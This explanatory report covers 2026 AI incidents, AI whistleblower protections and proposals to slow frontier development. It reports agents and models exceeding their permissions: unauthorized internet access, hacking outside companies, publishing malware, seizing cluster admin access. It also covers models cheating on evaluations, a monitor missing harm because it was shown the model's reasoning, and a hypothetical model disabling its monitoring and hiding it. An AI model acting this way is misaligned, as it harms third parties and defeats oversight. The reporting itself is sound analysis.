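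The most worrying part of the incident is how long OpenAI took to understand it. A team there had noticed the messages and the unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July did not realize their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An alarm led to an investigation on July 19, 11 days after the agents had rebuilt their message board. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had lost control of its agents for a time, and regained it by stopping the tests and locking away the main model.

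### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on July 30. The company found a fourth in August, then scanned about 481 million records of model activity without finding another as serious. Incidents this serious therefore appear to be very rare, even in training and testing.

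In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that all four incidents happened during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the models connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

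Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test this, Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the targets were real. It usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack once it realized its targets were real, but in most reruns it continued. A third knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it was allowed to.

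Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything from people and no goal beyond the exercise. This behavior is very different from a plot against humanity, but it can still defeat a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as if nothing real were at stake. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given that reasoning and about half without it.

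In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Training can evidently reduce the problem, but Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious it was.

Some security experts draw a milder lesson. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the companies' main failure was not containing their tests, and that familiar security practices would have helped. This fits the Anthropic cases well, since proper isolation would have prevented them, but it fits the Hugging Face incident less well because the agents there broke through the barriers. It also cannot explain a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the institute had deliberately given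 it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### How often do models cheat?

Models also break rules in ordinary tests. The UK institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

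Even a much lower rate would matter, because companies run agents millions of times. A model that cheated in 1% of runs would cheat in 10,000 out of a million, though most of those cases would probably be trivial. Models can also sometimes recognize a test, so they may cheat more often in real use.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute detected cheating in all of its capability evaluations, not only those involving hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, has also counted cases of cheating, but warns that its figures are counts of what a detection tool found, not absolute claims about a model. A model's measured rate may therefore depend partly on how easy its cheating is to spot.

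### How far is this from a loss of control?

People would permanently lose control of a model only if it kept running on computers its developer could not reach, obtained enough computing power to stay useful, and survived every attempt to remove it. No model did this in 2026. The Hugging Face agents showed some of the necessary skills, such as breaking into systems and coordinating in large numbers, but they used those skills to get a better test score.

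Amodei's forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet reasonably assumes that such skills will keep growing and that the faults will remain. But it also assumes that safeguards will fail on a much larger scale. The incidents provide little evidence about that, because the companies had deliberately switched some safeguards off. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. The evidence justifies treating a lasting loss of control as a serious possibility, but nobody can calculate its probability from so few incidents.

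### Marketing, market power and timing

Critics say the warnings are advertising, because a model that can threaten the world must also be good at ordinary work. After Anthropic's first disclosure, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting about beating OpenAI by three victims to one. The suspicion has a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

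Marketing is a poor explanation for the incident reports, though it might explain why a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI could not easily have kept quiet. Anthropic first suggested that its models had believed the targets were simulated, then withdrew this flattering explanation in September. It also admitted leaving some safety training out of the final Mythos 5, in part because employees found the version without it more usable, and now calls that decision a mistake. Meta, whose chief executive had lobbied against the government's testing order, confirmed an incident of its own, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

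A second charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, but that law spares small firms most of its duties, so it seems poorly suited to keeping newcomers out. The charge is more convincing against compulsory licenses, limits on open models, or an agreement among the leading companies to slow down, since each could protect companies that are already ahead.

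The timing of the September warnings also looks convenient and may have affected how widely they spread, but it cannot explain the concerns behind them. The warnings came shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and a reputation for powerful technology could raise the share price. They also came two months before the midterms, when both camps in the AI debate were spending heavily on candidates and alarm could win votes for regulation. But Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and described most of the same dangers in January, and he was asking to slow the growth that investors would be paying for.

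### Warnings that cost something

People are more likely to be sincere when they risk something by giving a warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares worth most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, though he eventually kept them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic just before its stock-market listing and probably gave up shares. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, although it denies that their safety concerns were the reason. Sacrifices like these make it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, but they do not show that the predictions are correct.

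The companies' own behavior is more mixed. OpenAI delayed some training after the July incident, and Anthropic restricted access to its first Mythos model in April. But Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with added safeguards, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei called for slower development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI published its progress toward self-improving AI while its chief scientist was hoping for a slowdown.

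Executives may believe their own warnings and still keep releasing models because they expect competitors to continue, an argument Amodei has openly made. The releases are therefore weak evidence of what executives believe, though they do show that governments cannot count on a worried company to hold back.

### Who becomes an insider, and what outsiders can see

People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so the average safety researcher would probably be worried even if the evidence were weak. The press adds to this effect by giving a dramatic resignation far more attention than the thousands of employees who stay. In the other direction, some of the most frightened people refuse to work for these companies, and those who join receive shares that give them a reason to be optimistic. Coxon and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are useful witnesses because neither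 had built a career mainly in safety.

Outsiders cannot easily correct for these biases, because companies control much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the cuts mattered, but readers must take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

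The Hugging Face investigation was more open but narrow. According to the statement that beSpacific (2026) reprinted, its three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and did not assess the company's safeguards or its response. They took no payment and said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* still objected that a company able to cut text and refuse future access has too much power over its investigators. The objection is fair, though the report does not seem to favor OpenAI, since it describes hundreds of agents attacking another company.

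Undisclosed evidence could be reassuring as well as alarming. Insiders may therefore be right for reasons they cannot share, but outsiders cannot give those reasons full weight.

### What do AI researchers in general think?

Surveys include people who have no connection to the leading companies. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is above the median but not unusual, though it covers only the next ten years.

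The answers are rough estimates, and the wording of the question clearly influenced them. The median was 10% when the question specified that people would be unable to control AI, and 5% when it allowed any cause, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. The survey also dates from October 2023, before the advances and incidents that changed Amodei's mind.

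Researchers have been more skeptical that human-level AI will arrive soon. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Most worked at universities and had less access to the newest models than insiders, but they had less to gain from an AI boom.

### The insiders' forecasting record

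Insiders have made many predictions whose dates have passed. The table gives five prominent ones.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google (2016): AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 to 2026 | Wrong by 2021, when AI matched radiologists only on some narrow tasks. Hospitals still needed them in 2026. |
| Dario Amodei (July 2023): without safeguards, AI could supply the missing steps for a biological attack in two to three years | July 2026 | Unclear. Anthropic's tests pointed to substantial help for an attacker, but no such attack is known. |
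| Elon Musk (March 2024): AI will probably be smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong. The best model METR had measured failed about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. |
| Dario Amodei (March 2025): AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Too early for the industry, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. |
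| OpenAI (autumn 2025): an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure. |

The last result deserves some skepticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company's agents were still failing more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Agents could meet the definition and still fail this often if they do very well on some long tasks and badly on some shorter ones, but such uneven performance would make them hard to rely on.

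People remember bold forecasts, so these examples are not a random sample. But they suggest that insiders are often right about the direction of progress and expect its effects too soon. A model may acquire an ability long before businesses, criminals or governments make full use of it. That is a reason to doubt Coxon's date of 2027 more than his general concern.

Outside forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The same top forecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so that low estimate rested partly on expecting slower progress than has occurred.

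Correcting for past mistakes can also go too far. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had made this look much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR's best measurement was 27 hours.

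## What happens to employees who speak out?

Employees who warned about the dangers of AI have risked their jobs and shares. American law gives them little protection unless they report illegal conduct, and it seldom covers warnings to the press or outside safety groups.

Lawmakers depend on employees who speak out because much of the evidence about frontier AI exists only inside the companies. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but they can't see how its training went, which internal tests it failed, or how close an accident came to causing harm. Incident reports fill only part of this gap because California's SB 53 mostly requires them after someone has been hurt.

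Companies do not always disclose safety problems, even when asked. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI. Its reply of August 31, 2026 did not mention that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained about this omission in October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They cited The New York Times for the warnings and for the executives' answer that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers did, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

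### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed it.

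Vox exposed these terms that month. OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed but said it had never taken back anyone's shares, according to The Decoder. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because few people would risk that much for the right to criticize a former employer.

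OpenAI withdrew the terms within days and told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promises. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. Vox then published company documents bearing Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. He may have signed them without reading closely, but a junior lawyer clearly did not write the provision alone.

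That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, raised the issue in a letter to Altman and later wrote a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of them signed anonymously. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

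1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding shares or other benefits that people have earned.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will let them raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

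The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories limited it by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

OpenAI had already met much of the first request by backing down on its exit agreements. SB 53 later made part of the second mandatory in California. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. The law does not require a channel to an independent organization, which became the main point of dispute two years later.

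### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

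OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

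Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported more details, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes. In early September, The Information had published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly uses a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and suspected them of passing on details of model designs.

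The three deny leaking to The Information and say they never shared confidential information outside the company. In their joint letter of October 8, they say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

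The three also warned in the letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. They urged the company to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside it, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. Someone leaking secrets might use disappearing messages, but so might anyone who values privacy, and their deletion removes evidence that could settle the question. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's permission, so some contact was to be expected, but that permission would not cover private chats about a new model's design. Wang's case suggests that contact with METR was not the only issue. Korbak's version could still be true despite OpenAI's denial, because a company could object to what an employee told an evaluator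 and classify it as mishandling information.

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Such cases can discourage other employees from speaking even when the company is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell approved evaluators, without revealing anything about the three.

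Casar and colleagues asked Altman on October 29 to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who talked to safety groups. They set a deadline of November 13, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer.

### Why a legal danger is hard to report

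Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. That works for fraud or illegal dumping but poorly for AI, because a company may be able to build and use a dangerous model without breaking any rule. California's general whistleblower law has this limitation, as do those of most states. New York's also protects private-sector employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

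Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, said California generally protects people who report concerns to the government or to someone inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups, and he withheld judgment on the dismissals. If he is right about the law, the three former OpenAI employees would probably have no whistleblower claim based on their contact with METR or Greenblatt, even if their account is true.

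**California's SB 53** partly fixes the first problem. It protects employees whose work involves safety incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from the company's activities. But the danger must reach the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues criticize as too high. SB 53 also protects these employees if they report a violation of the law itself, such as a company ignoring its published safety framework. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act.

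**The AI Whistleblower Protection Act**, which Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. It would protect workers who report violations of federal law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill's text, also covers security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says contractors would also qualify, and that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies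 from using employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Like the other pending bills, the proposal will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

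**EU law** still protects only workers who report a suspected breach, but the AI Act gives developers more legal duties. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered violations of the Act since August 2, 2026. Workers can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. The directive is therefore closer to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter than either American law is. But it does little for most employees of the leading developers, who work in the United States. They can send a report to the European Commission's AI Office but could hardly rely on European law to get their jobs back if they were fired.

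### An engineer with a worrying test result

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on making a large developer's models run faster. She sees the results of a test designed to tempt an unreleased model into misbehaving. The model switched off the software monitoring it and hid what it had done. Nobody was hurt, and the company doesn't have to report what happened because SB 53 excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. Her manager decides to keep using the model. She thinks it could do serious damage and wants to tell the authorities, but she can't say whether the damage would exceed the $1 billion that SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

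| Law | What she must reasonably believe | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | The company broke a law | Probably not |
| SB 53 | There is a danger from a catastrophic risk, or the company violated SB 53 | No, because managing safety incidents is not her job |
| New York's general law | There is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Probably, if she worked in New York |
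| Proposed federal act | The company failed to respond properly to a substantial danger | Probably |
| EU law | The company breached the AI Act | Probably, if she worked in the EU and the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk |

A colleague on the safety team would have a better chance under SB 53, but would still need good reason to think the danger was catastrophic.

The answer for California could change if the company had promised in its safety framework to stop using any model that disabled its monitoring. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53, so the general law would probably protect the engineer too. A detailed framework therefore protects employees more than a vague one, which gives a cautious company lawyer another reason to keep it vague.

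None of the three American laws or the federal bill would clearly protect her if she took the result to METR or a newspaper instead. Even if she told the right official, she might have to show that the company fired her for it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies, and outsiders can't easily find out who is right. SB 53 makes such cases easier for covered employees, who need only show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

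### Why companies want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of their computer systems could help a foreign government or a criminal group steal a model's weights. Insiders can also be a threat. In autumn 2026, authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. A company that fears spies has to investigate unexplained leaks. Even a well-meaning employee may pass a secret to someone who cannot protect it.

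Companies also spend heavily on training methods that a competitor could copy from a short description. If the three did reveal Astra's design, OpenAI lost something valuable, whatever their motives. A third concern is that a test report explaining how a model helped someone design a virus, or how a user got past its safeguards, could serve as instructions for an attacker.

But companies' confidentiality rules often cover much more than this. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, separates trade secrets from other confidential information. Trade secrets could help another organization copy a system, while internal discussions and facts about safety measures often give a competitor no advantage. For example, an employee could warn that nobody was monitoring a test properly without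 revealing how the model works, though the warning could help an attacker if it became public before the company fixed the problem.

Concerns about security and misuse are strong reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to withhold information about a danger from a government office that can protect secrets. The office would also need staff who understand the evidence, because an engineer may risk her job for nothing if she reports a model's deception to an official who cannot interpret the test.

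## How do insiders propose to slow AI development?

Insiders who want AI development to slow mostly ask governments to make that happen, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In July 2026 they asked for a way to slow it later if necessary. By the end of November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had outlined a law that would slow it by default.

### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means limiting how fast the most advanced AI systems improve so that safety work can keep up. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the speed of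 automated AI research.

Many of the signatories held senior positions. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. By mid-August it had 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026).

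The letter's signatories wanted the option to slow down later, but they did not say what the tools for doing so should be. Deseret News incorrectly described the letter as a request to slow down until people could be sure of controlling the models. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further than the letter, hoping that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The commentator Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* but would have asked for somewhat more.

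Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories were cautious because the government had just restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The vagueness probably also helped attract signatures, since people who disagreed about whether to slow down could agree that it should be possible. The letter is therefore good evidence that senior people at rival companies were worried, but it gives little indication of which policy they would accept.

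### How Amodei's position changed

Anthropic had supported laws that mainly require disclosure, such as California's SB 53, because it thought nobody knew enough about the dangers to write stricter rules. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws were no longer enough. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which can kill many people if badly designed, and proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He wanted to limit this power to a few specific dangers and to protect companies from political favoritism.

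That plan would have judged each model separately, so a company whose models passed could have kept improving them as fast as it liked. In September, alarmed by how quickly AI was improving and by the Hugging Face incident, Amodei called for slowing the growth of capabilities themselves. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had done so.

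Under his September plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are independent but work inside a company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) turned part of this into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He also wanted a federal law to let states adopt stricter rules in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law.

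### The five principles

**Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a frontier model's dangers whenever it starts to train the model or use it internally, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. The company would assess its own models, and its first assessment of each could only be a forecast, because nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do. A company could avoid a new assessment by continuing to train an old model instead of officially starting another. It could also write a short, vague assessment, and the frameworks that California requires already have this weakness.

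**Testing and auditing.** In June Amodei listed four areas to test: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Outsiders would run the tests, either a government agency or private organizations that it licenses. The November version would also let the authorities stop training inside a company, which matters because the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test rather than after a release.

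A developer could train a model to do well on the expected tests, or submit a version with stronger safeguards than the one it uses itself. The June plan also applied only to models above a computing threshold. As developers learn to build stronger models with less computation, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies to check whether they keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, which can order a bank to change, while evaluators from a nonprofit can only report what they find unless a law gives someone the power to act on it. A company could also keep sensitive discussions away from its evaluators or remove their evidence before publication.

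One proposal is a **speed limit on self-improvement**. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If a company could build a new model every 90 days and needed each model to build the next, it would produce about four generations a year. A 60-day wait before using each new model would reduce this to about 2.4, and a 90-day wait to two. The slowdown could be smaller, since staff could keep using the previous model during the wait.

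The waiting period is easy to measure, but someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A number would leave less room for argument, though a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at research. Work that serves two purposes creates another loophole. For example, a tool that finds faults in training software can make a model safer and also speed up work on its successor.

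**Pacing the frontier.** The last principle would stop a company from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He prefers the capability threshold because a company could continue by making its models safer. A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally, but inspectors could check it more easily because counting chips is simpler than measuring safety.

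Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is necessary. The center appears to be CAISI, the Commerce Department office that already tests models, under a new name. Congress would have to give it that power.

Experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they have good access to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company could exploit such uncertainty to keep training, so the law would need to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear.

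### How other leaders reacted

Amodei's September essay won quick support from competitors. Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Parekh adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July letter, had already named Hassabis among the leaders who publicly supported being able to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, disagreed.

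Altman had begun to move in this direction after the Hugging Face break-in, when he said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society "enough time" to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. These limits could be stricter than Amodei's plan because even a safe model might exceed them, but they require a measure of intelligence that everyone accepts.

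President Trump rejected the September proposal, and Parekh says "Washington" called the idea a hoax. Later that month Trump signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes outside evaluators but no limit on the speed of development. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that governments elsewhere had mixed reactions.

The executives' support has some value because it will be harder for them to oppose a law they have publicly called for. But they gave up nothing by praising an essay. Musk's support for a compulsory slowdown is especially uncertain, because he called Trump in May to object to even a voluntary testing scheme. A better test would be whether their companies support a specific bill. Congress may soon consider one, since Johnson notes that Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has called AI regulation a top priority for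 the new majority.

### Can companies slow down together?

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, doubts that any company can resist competitive pressure on its own. Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by going faster, whatever the others do.

Amodei agrees that a general slowdown needs government help, but he thinks one company can influence the rest through what he calls a "race to the top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work for measures that are cheap enough to copy, but it is less likely to work for long delays, because a company that also delays may lose customers as well as time. Amodei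 also admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a private agreement to delay better models could look like one. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger public safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

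In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for AI developers to coordinate pauses. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They could all resume once they had adequate precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to organize this, from public pressure to a legal duty, and saw antitrust law as an obstacle.

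Antitrust law is a strong argument against a private pact to slow AI development, but a legal duty to slow down would avoid most of this problem because companies that obey a law are not making a private deal. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting rules. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims.

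### What companies have done

Companies have already taken several steps, though outsiders can confirm only some of them.

| Step | When | How well can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to halt development | February 2026 | Well, because the company published its new policy |
| OpenAI pauses training | July to September 2026 | Partly. The company announced it, but accounts of the dates differ |
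| Anthropic admits evaluators from METR | October 2026 | Well, because METR has published its findings |
| Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models | Announced November 30, 2026 | Partly. A release would be visible, but the reasons for a delay are not |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Poorly so far, though METR's staff may be able to check |
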